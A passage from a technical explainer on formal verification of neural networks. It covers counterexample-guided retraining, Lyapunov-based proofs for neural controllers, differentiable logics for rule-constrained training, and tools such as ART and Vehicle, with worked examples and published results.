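- 0.8 − h1 − h2 lies in [−1.2, 0.8]
- after the ReLU, this becomes [0, 0.8]
- y lies in [0, 0.8]

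The extra layer makes the interval exact, and the network fits the data better than any network in the earlier table that has the property. But on the narrower range from −0.4 to 0.4, interval arithmetic puts h1 + h2 in [0, 0.8], so y again comes out as [0, 0.8], although its true maximum is 0.4. The network therefore satisfies "y ≤ 0.5" on that range, but interval arithmetic can't prove it.

Mirman and colleagues prove a stronger result for networks with a single hidden layer. For any perturbation radius α below 1, they construct a set of points, spaced 2 apart, that no such network can classify with an interval proof of robustness at that radius. The allowed ranges around the points don't overlap, so the task itself doesn't rule out robustness. The number of points needed grows at most in proportion to 1/α.

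By the three-point theorem, every network has some true property that interval analysis can't prove, but it may not be the property a developer cares about. The one-layer theorem rules out whole tasks, but only for networks with one hidden layer, and the networks in the tables above have several.

Later work is more encouraging about what is possible in principle. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (2025) shows that networks computing with the rounded numbers that real computers use can represent a very wide range of functions in a form that interval analysis can handle. It doesn't show that gradient descent would find these networks or that they would be small enough to use.

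## How can a verifier's counterexamples be used to retrain a model?

A developer can add each counterexample to the training data, train the model a little more and run the verifier again, repeating this until the verifier proves the property or time runs out. A proof guarantees that the finished model has the property, but getting the loop to end in one is hard.

### The loop on the small network

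Researchers who design controllers call this loop counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, or CEGIS. As an algorithm, it goes like this:

1. Train the model on the ordinary data.
2. Run the verifier.
3. If the verdict is "proven", stop and keep these weights.
4. If the verdict is "violated", add the counterexample to the training data with a target output that satisfies the property. Train some more and go back to step 2.
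5. If the verdict is "unknown", give the verifier more time or split the input range. If the total time runs out, stop without a proof.

For robustness, the target in step 4 is the label of the original image. For other properties, the developer must choose a target or penalise the violation directly.

Take the small network from earlier, y = w1·ReLU(x) + w2·ReLU(−x), and the property "y ≤ 0.8 for every x from −1 to 1". Suppose the loss penalises any excess over 0.8 at the stored counterexamples, strongly enough to outweigh the ordinary loss there.

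| Check | w1 | w2 | Verdict | What training does next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Violated at x = 1, where y = 1 | Lowers w1 to 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1 | Violated at x = −1, where y = 1 | Lowers w2 to 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | Proven | Stops |

The network now computes 0.8·|x|, which is the best fit to |x| that the property allows. Training on interval bounds gave 0.4·|x|, with nine times the squared error.

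### Why the loop may not end

This worked in three checks because the verifier returned the worst input each time, but a verifier only has to return some input that breaks the property. At the start, every x above 0.8 breaks it. If the verifier returns the middle of that range, 0.9, training lowers w1 until the output there is exactly 0.8. Every x above 0.9 still breaks the property, so the next counterexample is 0.95, then 0.975, and so on. After ten counterexamples, w1 is about 0.8002 and the property is still false, as it will be after a thousand.

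The remedy is to set a target slightly stricter than the property requires. If the target at each counterexample is 0.79 instead of 0.8, four counterexamples are enough to fix w1.

Old violations can also come back. If the developer dropped x = 1 from the data after the first round, the ordinary examples would move w1 back towards 1 while training was lowering w2. Keeping every counterexample in the data prevents this, but only at those exact inputs. In a larger network, nearly every weight affects the outputs for many inputs, so correcting one input can break the property at another that no stored example covers. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* that further training can create counterexamples even in regions where the property had already been proven.

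Sometimes no model of the chosen kind can satisfy the property. The loop then produces counterexamples however long it runs, and they look just like those for a property the model could satisfy after a few more rounds of retraining.

### Retraining an aircraft-taxiing system

TaxiNet is an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a runway. A neural network uses pictures from a camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its angle to that line, and a hand-written controller uses those estimates to steer. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) tested and retrained TaxiNet with VerifAI, a toolkit that searches simulated conditions for failures.

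About 4,000 random runs in a flight simulator tested TaxiNet with different starting positions and headings, clouds, rain and times of day. The aircraft started up to 8 metres from the centre line. It had ten seconds to get within 1.5 metres of the line and then had to stay there for the rest of the 30-second run. TaxiNet managed this in 55% of runs, and in 9.1% the aircraft left the runway.

These counterexamples come from simulation, not from a formal verifier. A failed run shows a violation, at least in the simulator, but successful runs don't prove that there are no violations.

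People can understand these counterexamples, which is a big advantage over ones made of slightly altered pixels. Each failure comes with a time, a place and a type of weather, so Fremont and colleagues could plot the failures and look for patterns. TaxiNet did badly in the early morning and about 1,450 metres along the runway, where another runway crosses it. It also did badly on clear afternoons, even though the pictures were bright. The researchers suspected the aircraft's own shadow, and when they turned shadows off in the simulator, the afternoon fluctuations went away. When they gave the controller the aircraft's true position instead of the network's estimate, all the failures they retested disappeared, so the network had caused them.

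They then trained new networks on new images, using the same amount of data as before:

| Training images | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original set | 55% | 9.1% |
| New random sample of conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| New sample, spread more evenly | 83% | 0.6% |
| New sample with extra images from the start of the runway and the crossing | 86% | 0.5% |

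Most of the improvement came from a broader training set that didn't target the failures. The testers didn't know which images Boeing had originally used, so the first set may have been narrow. Concentrating on the failures added about three more points but made the network worse on the rest of the runway.

Fremont and colleagues also tried adding counterexamples to the existing data, as the loop prescribes. This did no better than generating a larger training set from scratch. They ran only one round, so the experiment gives little evidence about what ten rounds would do. Still, the result is fairly discouraging for the idea that counterexamples are unusually valuable training data, and in this experiment they were more useful for diagnosis.

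### Checking earthquake models against physics

A developer can also use counterexamples to decide which constraint to put on a model. In *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, Kumar (2026) studied models that predict whether an earthquake will make the ground slide sideways towards a "free face" such as a river bank. The data cover 7,291 sites from the 2011 Christchurch earthquake, with four measurements for each: groundwater depth, distance to the nearest free face, slope, and peak ground acceleration (a measure of how hard the ground shook).

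The models add up the outputs of many small decision trees. Each tree only compares measurements with thresholds, so the total score is constant within each of a finite number of boxes. An SMT solver can therefore always reach a definite verdict, given enough time. Kumar checked four properties:

- **Groundwater:** if the groundwater is more than 5 metres down, the model doesn't predict spreading.
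- **Shaking:** stronger shaking never lowers the predicted risk.
- **Distance:** if the site is more than 2.5 km from a free face and the shaking is below 0.35 g, the model doesn't predict spreading.
- **Flat ground:** the same as the distance property, but only for sites with a slope below 0.1%.

Any model with the distance property automatically has the flat-ground property, so there are really only three separate requirements.

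An unconstrained model built with XGBoost, a popular tool for such models, was 82.5% accurate and violated all four properties. Kumar then imposed a monotonicity constraint, which stops the predicted risk from falling as the shaking gets stronger. The constrained model satisfied the shaking property, but its accuracy fell to 69.3%, and a second solver run showed that it still violated the other three.

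A monotonicity constraint controls only the direction of a measurement's effect. Predicted risk can fall steadily as groundwater depth increases and still be too high at 5.01 metres if the other measurements raise it. Ordinary testing would probably have missed the remaining faults, because only four training sites meet the conditions of the distance property and only one meets those of the flat-ground property.

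Kumar also constrained all four measurements at once in another type of tree model, an explainable boosting machine. That model satisfied every property except the groundwater one, which it narrowly missed, and its accuracy was 67.2%. None of the 33 variants Kumar compared satisfied all four properties with an accuracy above 80%.

An accuracy of 67.2% is only about nine points better than that of a model that always answers "no spreading". Such a model would be right about 58% of the time, since 58% of the sites didn't spread, and it would satisfy all four properties. Three of the properties also have a simpler fix. A developer could take the model that already has the shaking property and add a rule that gives the lowest possible score wherever the groundwater or distance condition applies. The combined model would satisfy all four properties with no further training. Counterexamples are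 a good way to discover that such a rule is missing, but adding it directly is sometimes better than retraining.

### What a Lyapunov function proves

Counterexample loops are common in research on neural-network controllers, where the usual goal is to prove that a system settles at a target state. A drone should return to a steady hover after a gust, for example. Nobody can follow every possible trajectory forever, so researchers look for a Lyapunov function V, which assigns each state a number that behaves like energy. For a system that moves in steps, Li and colleagues give these conditions in their tutorial:

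- V is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else.
- From every state x in the region, V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x), where κ is some fixed positive number.

After t steps, V is at most (1 − κ)^t times its starting value, so it shrinks towards zero and the system approaches its target. The proof only has to cover one step from each state, which avoids the looseness that builds up when a verifier follows a controller over many steps.

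For example, suppose the state is a single number x and the target is 0. Without control, x grows by 20% per step. The controller adds a correction u between −0.1 and 0.1, so the next state is 1.2x + u. Suppose the controller chooses u = −0.7x, clipped to that range, and V(x) = |x|.

| x | u | Next x | Change in V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.07 | 0.05 | falls by 50% |
| 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.38 | falls by 5% |
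| 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.5 | none |
| 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.62 | rises |

With κ = 0.05, V falls fast enough from every state between −0.4 and 0.4, so the system provably settles from anywhere in that range. Its *region of attraction*, the full set of starting states from which it settles, extends up to 0.5 on each side. If a developer demands a proof up to 0.6, the verifier will keep returning counterexamples however long the controller trains, because the strength of the push sets the limit.

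Verifiers work on boxes, so the developer chooses a box of states and a level ρ. The region to prove is the part of the box where V is below ρ. For every state in the box, the verifier must show either that V is at least ρ, or that V falls fast enough and the next state is still in the box. Otherwise, the system could jump to a state outside the box, where the verifier hasn't checked V. For continuous-time systems, V's rate of change must instead be at most −κ·V.

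A barrier function is a related tool for proving that a system stays safe, whether or not it settles. It's a function h that is zero or positive exactly on the safe states, and its rate of change must never be below −α·h for some positive α. As h approaches zero, the rate at which it can fall does too, so the system can't leave the safe states.

*Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes a general recipe for proofs of this kind. A neural network learns a candidate function from samples, and a solver then uses a full description of the system to check that it meets the required conditions. The training doesn't have to be reliable, because a bad candidate fails the check. Computer scientists prove that a program terminates by using a similar function, whose value falls at every step and can't fall forever.

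These proofs, too, hold only if the equations for the system's motion are correct.

### Training the controller and the proof together

Developers usually train the controller and V at the same time. They can build V so that its first condition holds automatically, which leaves only the condition on the next state to learn. For example, V can be the absolute difference between a network's output at x and its output at the target, plus a term that grows with distance from the target.

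In a counterexample loop, the developer searches the box for states where V doesn't fall fast enough or where the next state lies outside the box, then trains both networks to reduce the violations there. The loss also has to reward a large region where V is below ρ. Otherwise training can make V large nearly everywhere, and the property then holds only in a region too small to be useful.

Recent versions of this loop mostly use gradient-based attacks rather than a verifier to find counterexamples. Shi and colleagues explain that these attacks replaced SMT solvers and integer programming because they are faster. The verifier runs at the end, so these loops are closer to adversarial training followed by a proof than to the algorithm at the start of this section.

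### Counterexamples compared with bounds

The main criticism of counterexample loops is that they produce controllers that are slow to verify, because the loss does not reward tight bounds. Shi and colleagues therefore train on the verifier's bounds instead, as in certified training. Unlike certified training for images, their method, CT-BaB, has to cover a whole box of states, and bounds over a region that large are too loose to be useful.

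To tighten the bounds, they divide the box into smaller boxes and treat each as a training example. The loss is an upper bound on the violation anywhere in the small box. After each pass through the data, they halve every box that still lacks a proof, along whichever dimension gives the lowest loss. For one model of a drone, training began with 46,336 boxes and ended with 29 million. About 4% of these still had no proof, and the verifier α,β-CROWN verified those by splitting them further.

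Shi and colleagues compare CT-BaB with a counterexample loop by Yang and colleagues (2024). Each pair of figures below lists the counterexample loop first and CT-BaB second. The size of the proven region is an area or volume in the units of the state variables, so it can only be compared within a row.

| System | State variables | Size of the proven region | Verification time | Training plus verification |
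|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 239 / 505 | 33 s / 1.8 s | 8.9 min / 1.7 min |
| Path tracking | 2 | 18.3 / 20.8 | 39 s / 3.0 s | 13.1 min / 3.4 min |
| Inverted pendulum, partly observed | 4 | 6.3 / 12.2 | 94 s / 5.3 s | 8.8 min / 11.9 min |
| 2D quadrotor | 6 | 3.3 / 54.4 | 1.1 h / 49 s | 1.24 h / 1.51 h |
| 2D quadrotor, partly observed | 8 | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ / 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 8.9 h / 0.8 h | 9.0 h / 2.8 h |

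(A 2D quadrotor is a drone that moves in a vertical plane. In the partly observed versions, another network has to estimate the state from sensor readings, and the estimation errors count as extra state variables.)

Training on bounds gives larger regions and faster verification in every row. The comparison seems fair, since three of CT-BaB's four developers had also worked on the counterexample loop. But the total time doesn't always fall. For the fully observed quadrotor, verification drops from over an hour to 49 seconds, while training rises from 8 minutes to an hour and a half, so the whole process takes longer.

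Li and colleagues say in their tutorial that a 2D quadrotor controller trained on bounds is five times faster to verify, but the table implies a factor of about 80. They don't explain the lower figure, which may come from an earlier version of the experiments.

In this method, training also passes information to the verifier, which reuses the boxes that training produced. This accounts for part of the speed-up in the table. If α,β-CROWN has to start splitting from scratch, the fully observed quadrotor takes 144 seconds instead of 49. The partly observed one doesn't finish in 12 hours, while the counterexample loop takes 8.9 hours on a region 164 times smaller.

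The increases in region size are smaller than they look, because a region's volume grows much faster than its width when there are many dimensions. A six-dimensional region with 16 times the volume extends only about 60% further in each direction. Even the larger region fills only about 1% of the quadrotor's box. The networks are also tiny, with eight neurons in each hidden layer of the controller, and V is a quadratic formula instead of a network for all but the two-variable systems. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their work, like earlier research, has handled only systems with few state variables.

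### Why the starting point matters

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, keep the counterexample loop but use it only at the end of training. They argue that it works for refining a controller that is already nearly right, but that otherwise counterexamples accumulate faster than training can remove them. They also object to fixing the box in advance, because a proof cannot cover anything outside it.

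In their first stage, they look for a working controller and a rough estimate of its region of attraction. They rely on Zubov's theorem, which describes a Lyapunov function that stays below 1 inside the true region of attraction and approaches 1 at its edge. One such function adds up the system's distance from its target over all future time and rescales the total to between 0 and 1. If the system never settles, the total is infinite and the function equals 1.

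The method trains on states from both sides of the region's currently estimated edge, because training only on states outside tends to shrink the region and training only on states inside gives no reason to enlarge it. Random sampling doesn't produce a good mixture when there are many state variables. For the cart-pole, a cart that balances a pole, the final region filled less than 1% of the box, so nearly every random state would have been outside the region. The method also enlarges the box to include the states that successful trajectories reach. The counterexample loop starts only after these steps, again using an attack to find violations.

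An ablation, which removed parts of the method to see what each contributed, supports the argument about the starting point. On the cart-pole and the 2D quadrotor, the counterexample loop alone never passed even the weakest test, which checked whether sampled trajectories settled. The first stage alone always passed that test but never survived an attack. With both stages, every cart-pole run ended in a formal proof.

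The regions are far larger than those from CT-BaB, which Li and colleagues also ran. But the kind of evidence changes as the systems grow:

| System | State variables | Region, CT-BaB | Region, two-stage method | Evidence for the two-stage region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum, large torque | 2 | 488 | 2,947 | Proof, in 3.6 s |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 0.93 | 306 | Proof, in 21 h |
| 2D quadrotor | 6 | 45 | 6.6 million | An attack found no violation |
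| 3D quadrotor | 12 | not tested | 1.2 billion | Over a million sampled trajectories settled |

The pendulum result in Shi and colleagues' experiments shows convincingly that a fixed box was limiting the other methods. The pendulum's entire box has an area of 576, so no proof within it could have covered an area of 2,947.

Li and colleagues describe their region for the 2D quadrotor as more than 150,000 times larger than the previous best, but this compares a region that survived an attack with regions that have a formal proof. They did show, in a proof that took 58 hours, that the quadrotor can't leave one particular set of states once it is inside, but this doesn't establish that it ever settles. For the 12-variable drone, longer attacks often still found counterexamples after a long counterexample loop. The two-stage method also treats motion as continuous, which is harder to verify than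 the series of steps used in CT-BaB.

The same experiments show that training on bounds can be unreliable. Over five runs with different random seeds, CT-BaB succeeded only once on the cart-pole and twice on the pendulum with a weaker motor. The two-stage method succeeded every time on both.

### Bounding where the system goes

Chaudhury and colleagues train on bounds on the vehicle's future positions, as described earlier, and use neither counterexamples nor a Lyapunov function. They object that in a counterexample loop it isn't obvious which states to sample in each round, or how many. Their loss penalises the size of the bounding boxes, their overlap with obstacles, and any change in them late in the run. Another term pulls the centre of each box towards the goal.

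That last term can produce a guarantee with no time limit. In one experiment, the bounding box for step 23 lay entirely inside the box for step 22. Because the bounds are sound, a vehicle in the step-22 box must still be inside it one step later, and therefore forever. The box was about 5.5 units by 1, around a goal of 1 by 1, so the proof shows that the vehicle stays near the goal, but not necessarily in it.

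Training took 45 seconds on the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard test system, compared with 188 seconds for an earlier method that estimated the gradients numerically. Chaudhury and colleagues also trained a controller for a drone with six state variables, and the computed bounds avoided two obstacles over all 20 time steps.

That guarantee covers 20 steps from one small set of starting states, whereas a Lyapunov proof covers every later step from anywhere in the region. The two "six-variable quadrotors" also differ. Shi and colleagues' drone has to tilt to move sideways, while the controller here sets the acceleration in each direction directly, which makes its system much easier to steer.

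### An exact verifier inside the loop

*Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) returns to the original idea of a loop in which a formal verifier supplies the counterexamples. It learns only the Lyapunov function and treats the controller as a fixed part of the system.

V is a ReLU network, so it is linear within each of its regions. Hyperlyve can therefore prove that V is positive by checking only the corners of each region, much as checking −1, 0 and 1 was enough for the small network. Hyperlyve must also check that V falls. V's slope is constant within a region, so the only complicated part left is the system's motion, which Hyperlyve handles by branch and bound, one region at a time. A general verifier such as α,β-CROWN has to bound V and the motion together, and those bounds get loose quickly.

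Because the regions are separate problems, Hyperlyve can check them in parallel and return a counterexample for each one that fails. In one illustration, a network with eight neurons divides a two-variable system into 16 regions, and ten of them contain violations. A single check then produces ten counterexamples for training, one from each region where V is wrong.

Yarbrough and colleagues report that Hyperlyve lists the regions of a network more than 150 times faster than competing tools and proves stability for some systems that other current verifiers can't handle. They also prove that checking a Lyapunov function of this kind is coNP-complete, like verifying ReLU networks in general. A faster verifier therefore shortens each round of the loop but doesn't remove the exponential worst case.

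## How can requirements other than robustness be written into training?

Developers can turn almost any logical requirement into a penalty that is zero when the model meets the requirement and grows with the size of the violation. If the penalty is computed from sound bounds over a whole region of inputs, a value of zero proves that the model meets the requirement throughout that region. A zero penalty at sample inputs doesn't prove this for any other input. For some requirements, developers can instead design the network so that it can't violate them.

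### From a rule to a penalty

A *differentiable logic* is a set of rules for translating logical formulas into penalties that gradient descent can lower. A widely used one is DL2, which Fischer, Balunović and colleagues (2019) introduced in *DL2*. Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2024), in *Comparing differentiable logics for learning with logical constraints*, set out its rules:

- "a ≤ b" becomes max(a − b, 0), the amount by which a exceeds b.
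- "A and B" becomes the sum of the two penalties.
- "A or B" becomes their product, which is zero if either penalty is zero.
- "Not (a ≤ b)" becomes "b < a".
- "If A then B" becomes "not A, or B".

The penalty for "if a ≤ b then c ≤ d" is therefore max(b − a, 0) × max(c − d, 0), ignoring a constant that handles ties.

Fuzzy logics give each statement a truth value from 0 (false) to 1 (true). In the version that Flinkow and colleagues use, "a ≤ b" has the value 1 − max(a − b, 0)/(|a| + |b|). Fuzzy logics differ in how they combine such values. In Reichenbach logic, "if A then B" has the value 1 − A + A·B. The loss is 1 minus that value, which is A·(1 − B).

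Suppose a network estimates the distance a to an obstacle and recommends a speed c, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The rule is "if the estimated distance is at most 0.6, the speed is at most 0.5". The network recommends a speed of 0.9.

| | Estimated distance 0.2: rule broken | Estimated distance 0.7: rule doesn't apply |
|---|---|---|
| DL2 penalty | 0.16 | 0 |
| DL2 slope for distance / speed | −0.4 / 0.4 | 0 / 0 |
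| Reichenbach penalty | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Reichenbach slope for distance / speed | 0 / 0.51 | −0.20 / 0.47 |

Training changes each output in the direction that reduces the loss. At a distance of 0.2, DL2 lowers the speed but raises the distance estimate just as strongly. A network that overestimates distances would satisfy the rule without being any safer. Reichenbach logic lowers only the speed, because "0.2 ≤ 0.6" already has a truth value of 1, which small changes in the distance don't affect.

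At 0.7 the rule no longer applies, so DL2 leaves the network alone. Reichenbach logic still counts "0.7 ≤ 0.6" as 92% true, so it keeps pushing the distance up and the speed down. (Flinkow and colleagues classify DL2 as unable to weaken the "if" part of a rule, but the −0.4 in the table does exactly that.)

### What the comparisons found

Flinkow and colleagues trained small image classifiers with DL2 and several fuzzy logics. For each training image, they used an attack to search for an altered version that broke the rule as badly as possible, then trained the classifier to lower the penalty on that version.

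One rule applied to German traffic signs, sorted into six groups such as speed limits and danger signs. The network's total probability for each group had to be at most 0.02 or at least 0.98, so that a network unsure about a speed limit would confuse it with another speed limit rather than a stop sign. Ordinary training satisfied this rule on 63.6% of attacked images. Training with the logics raised the share to between 88.6% and 94.2% and lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point.

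"If–then" rules caused more trouble. On CIFAR-10, one rule was "if 'cat' has a probability of at least 0.1, then 'dog' is at least as probable as 'frog'", and there was a similar rule for each of the other nine classes. These are some of the results:

| Logic | Accuracy | Rules hold under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.8% | 37.0% |
| DL2 | 65.5% | 61.7% |
| Gödel | 58.9% | 86.1% |
| Łukasiewicz | 18.7% | 97.1% |
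| Reichenbach | 13.1% | 13.3% |

Random guessing would be right 10% of the time, so the network that scored best on obeying the rules was almost useless as a classifier. It had learned to keep the "if" parts of the rules false, for example by giving "cat" a low probability even when the picture showed a cat. The worked example suggests that this happens partly because some fuzzy losses keep pushing a probability down even when it is already below the threshold. DL2 stops at that point and Gödel logic never changes the "if" part, which fits their much smaller effect on accuracy.

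A network can also satisfy a rule in an unintended way without losing accuracy. Another rule, for handwritten digits, applied whenever the even digits had a combined probability of at least 0.6. It required the even digits other than the correct one to be, together, at least three times as probable as all the odd digits. The same applied with odd and even swapped. Shown a 7, a network could give 25% to "7" and 15% to each of the five even digits. It would answer correctly and satisfy the rule while assigning a 75% probability to the digit being even. With four of the logics, the networks did put one group's total above the threshold for every image and the other's below it. Accuracy stayed near 91%, and the rule held on more than 99% of attacked images.

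Reichenbach logic was the only one tested whose "if–then" closely followed the ordinary rules of inference, yet it had the lowest accuracy on CIFAR-10. Flinkow and colleagues conclude that strong gradients matter more than such logical properties, and that the best choice of logic depends on the task. Because papers define these logics differently, *Logic of Differentiable Logics* (Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2023) proposes a common language for defining and comparing them.

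The same approach works for controllers. *Machine Learning with Verifiable Guarantees*, a set of slides by Flinkow and Monahan (March 2026), describes a gliding drone that should pitch up when it is just above its intended path, moving fast and pitching down quickly. The ordinary network never satisfied this rule in their tests. Trained with DL2, the network satisfied it on 95.3% of attacked inputs, but its typical error on the original task more than tripled.

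### Why a low penalty isn't a proof

With both weights at 1, the small network from earlier breaks the property "y ≤ 0.8 for every x from −1 to 1". But the DL2 penalty is zero at x = 0.5, so training on that input alone would never correct the network. An attack can search for worse inputs, but it may miss them.

Flinkow and colleagues measured how much attacks miss. They trained a very small network on handwritten digits to keep the correct class's score above 3 while each pixel changed by up to 0.4. When they trained with DL2, attacks on the test images found no violations. They then ran the verifier Marabou for up to 30 seconds on each of 500 images. It proved the property for 73 and timed out on 144, so it must have found counterexamples for the other 283. When they trained with fuzzy logic, attacks again found no violations, and Marabou proved the property for only 27 images.

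Part of the problem is that DL2's penalty is flat wherever the property holds, so an attack that starts there has no slope to follow towards a violation. Flinkow and Monahan therefore replace max(z, 0) with softplus, log(1 + e^z), a smooth curve that always has some slope. They tested this on pictures of dice, where the network must not report two opposite faces as visible at once. When pixels could change by up to 16/255, the share of images for which this rule was proved rose from 1.5% with DL2 to 91.2% with softplus, while accuracy fell from 82.6% to 78.9%.

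This work is unfinished, and the percentages for the rule are all multiples of 1/68, which suggests a test on only 68 images. Still, the result shows that better attacks during training can make a final proof much more likely.

### Training on regions until the penalty is a proof

*ART* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) computes the penalty from bounds on every output the network can produce for inputs in a region. Its small example is a car's warning system that takes an object's speed and direction and either reports or ignores the object. For every object that is in front of the car and not moving away, "report" must score higher than "ignore".

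In the untrained network, interval arithmetic bounds the score for "report" between −4.25 and 6.25 and the score for "ignore" between 0.125 and 7.625. These bounds allow "ignore" to lead by as much as 11.875, and ART's penalty is proportional to this largest possible lead. Splitting the speed and direction ranges in half reduces it to 9.125, so at least 2.75 of the 11.875 came from loose bounds and not from any real input.

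ART repeats these steps:

1. Compute bounds and a penalty for each region.
2. Take a gradient step on the sum of the penalties plus the ordinary loss.
3. Cut the regions with the largest penalties in half, each along the input that seems most likely to reduce the penalty.

When every penalty is zero, no input in any region can break the property. Together the regions cover the whole range, so training ends with a proof that the property holds. The example took 11 rounds and 76 regions.

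Splitting can also help ART avoid some of the accuracy lost to loose bounds. On the small network, the interval limit for the whole range is w1 + w2, and training on it drove both weights down to 0.4. If ART cuts the range at x = 0, the limits on the two halves are w1 and w2. The penalty then disappears once both weights reach 0.8, the best values the property allows.

#### Results on ACAS Xu

Lin and colleagues used ART on all 45 of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, 36 of which broke at least one of their properties. The original training data weren't public, so they sampled 10,000 training inputs and 5,000 test inputs for each network and used that network's own answers as the correct ones. "Agreement" in this table is therefore the share of test inputs on which the retrained network gives the same advice as the original:

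| Networks | Training | Met all their properties | Average agreement | Lowest agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 that broke a property | ART | 100% | 96.1% | 90.4% |
| 36 that broke a property | ART without splitting | 94.4% | 94.5% | 87.9% |
| 9 that had passed | ART | 100% | 96.3% | 93.8% |
| 9 that had passed | ART without splitting | 88.9% | 94.3% | 86.3% |

Training took an average of 69 seconds per network with splitting and 58 seconds without it. Both times are short for networks on which some Reluplex checks had taken days. Splitting also helped with both proofs and accuracy.

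The loss of accuracy is harder to judge. A retrained network should disagree with the original where the original gives unsafe advice, so the nine safe networks are the better test. ART changed their advice on nearly 4% of inputs. Some of that change may come from retraining on only 10,000 points, and there was no control run without the properties. Katz and colleagues had also judged nearly all the original violations acceptable, so ART may have lost some accuracy by correcting harmless behaviour.

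For comparison, Lin and colleagues retrained eight of the networks, either on inputs sampled from the properties' input ranges or on counterexamples from a verifier. Both approaches failed in most cases, and the counterexample loop stopped improving within 20 passes through the data. This agrees with the earlier evidence that counterexample loops often fail to end in a proof, though Lin and colleagues were comparing the loop with their own method.

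ART doesn't always prove every property either. On a dataset about whether two vehicles will collide, it proved 481 of 500 properties and then stopped improving. The original network satisfied 328 but was 99.9% accurate, while the network trained with ART was 96.8% accurate. Splitting the input space into regions also depends on having few inputs. Halving the range of each of the five ACAS Xu inputs gives 32 regions, but doing the same for the 784 pixels in an image of a handwritten digit would give 2⁷⁸⁴.

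### One specification for training and verification

The mismatch described earlier can arise because developers normally write the requirement twice, once for training and once for verification.

The verifier's version is particularly easy to get wrong. Most verifiers accept a format called VNN-LIB. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that a one-line definition of robustness around an image can take a couple of thousand lines in this format. The writer also has to convert by hand "this holds for every input" into "find an input for which it fails". Because the format has no formally defined meaning, nobody can prove that a translation into it is correct.

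Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, in *Vehicle*, describe a language for writing the requirement once. Its compiler can produce three things from it:

- a loss function for training in TensorFlow, using DL2 or one of four fuzzy logics
- queries for Marabou
- a statement for Agda, an interactive theorem prover in which people construct proofs and the software checks every step

Daggitt and colleagues have proved that the loss and the Marabou queries are logically equivalent "in some general sense", which rules out one kind of mismatch between them. Training on the loss still doesn't guarantee that the network meets the requirement. Vehicle also can't use Marabou to check non-linear requirements, or those that mix "for every" with "there exists" in certain ways, because Marabou doesn't accept them.

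### The embedding gap

People usually care about the system around a network. Daggitt and colleagues describe a car on a straight road 6 metres wide in a changing crosswind. Its position sensor can be wrong by up to 0.25 metres, and the wind speed shifts by at most 1 per time step. A network reads the current and previous sensor values and decides how to change the car's sideways velocity. They want to prove that the car never leaves the road.

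They divide the proof into three steps:

1. If the controller meets a certain condition, the car stays on the road. Whenever both readings are within 3.25 metres of the centre, the controller's output plus twice the current reading minus the previous one must lie between −1.25 and 1.25. They prove this step in Agda.
2. If the network meets a matching condition on its own inputs and outputs, the controller meets the condition in metres.
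3. The network meets that matching condition. Marabou proves this step.

The middle step is necessary because the network doesn't work in metres. The software around it converts positions between −4 and 4 metres to values between 0 and 1, so 3.25 metres from the centre becomes 0.09375 on one side and 0.90625 on the other. If x0 and x1 are the rescaled readings and y is the output, the condition requires 16·x0 − 8·x1 + y to lie between 2.75 and 5.25, numbers that mean little to someone who knows about cars.

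Daggitt and colleagues call the lack of a practical way to prove this step the *embedding gap*. An interactive theorem prover can reason about arbitrary conversion code, which network verifiers can't, but someone would have to write out the network's version of the condition by hand, and for a larger network that could involve tens of thousands of inputs. Doing the whole proof in an interactive prover would also be difficult, since the largest network anyone had verified entirely in one had only a few hundred neurons.

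Vehicle derives the rescaled condition automatically, sends it to Marabou and exports the result, in metres, to Agda. It also stores a fingerprint of the network file. If someone retrains the network, the fingerprint no longer matches and the Agda proof fails, which prevents accidental use of an outdated proof.

However, Agda accepts Vehicle's report without checking Marabou's work, and Daggitt and colleagues haven't formally verified the part of Vehicle that exports results to Agda. They also call the car example a toy scenario. A real car would need a much more complicated model of the road and the vehicle, and its controller would have other goals, such as reaching a destination.

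### Building the requirement into the network

Some requirements can be built into a network's weights, so they hold without a penalty or a verifier. Suppose developers need a *monotone network*, one whose output never falls when a particular input rises. ReLU never decreases as its input rises, and neither does a sum with non-negative weights, so a ReLU network has this property if the weights on that input and all the weights in later layers are non-negative. Developers can ensure this by writing each of those weights as e^v and training v, since e^v is always positive.

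Requiring non-negative weights limits the functions a ReLU network can represent. Its output can rise faster and faster as the input grows, but it can't level off. The capped network from the discussion of interval bounds, y = 0.8 − ReLU(0.8 − h1 − h2), levels off only because it uses negative weights. Other activation functions avoid this limitation. As with the monotone tree models, however, monotonicity doesn't keep a prediction below a threshold.

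Developers can enforce a threshold by adding an output layer that replaces any forbidden output with the nearest allowed one, an operation called projection. For "y ≤ 0.8", the layer computes min(y, 0.8). With this layer and both weights set to 1, the small network computes |x| capped at 0.8 and has a mean squared error of 0.0027, compared with 0.013 for the best weights without the cap.

Projection also works with several outputs. In Lin and colleagues' warning system, one object in front of the car gets 1.5 for "report" and 5.25 for "ignore". The nearest pair of scores in which "report" is at least as high as "ignore" is 3.375 for both, and a small margin would break the tie. ART's penalty for this output is the distance between the original and corrected pairs, so ART trains the network to make the correction that a projection layer would apply directly. If the rule holds only for some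 inputs, the layer can check the input first and leave the scores for other inputs unchanged.

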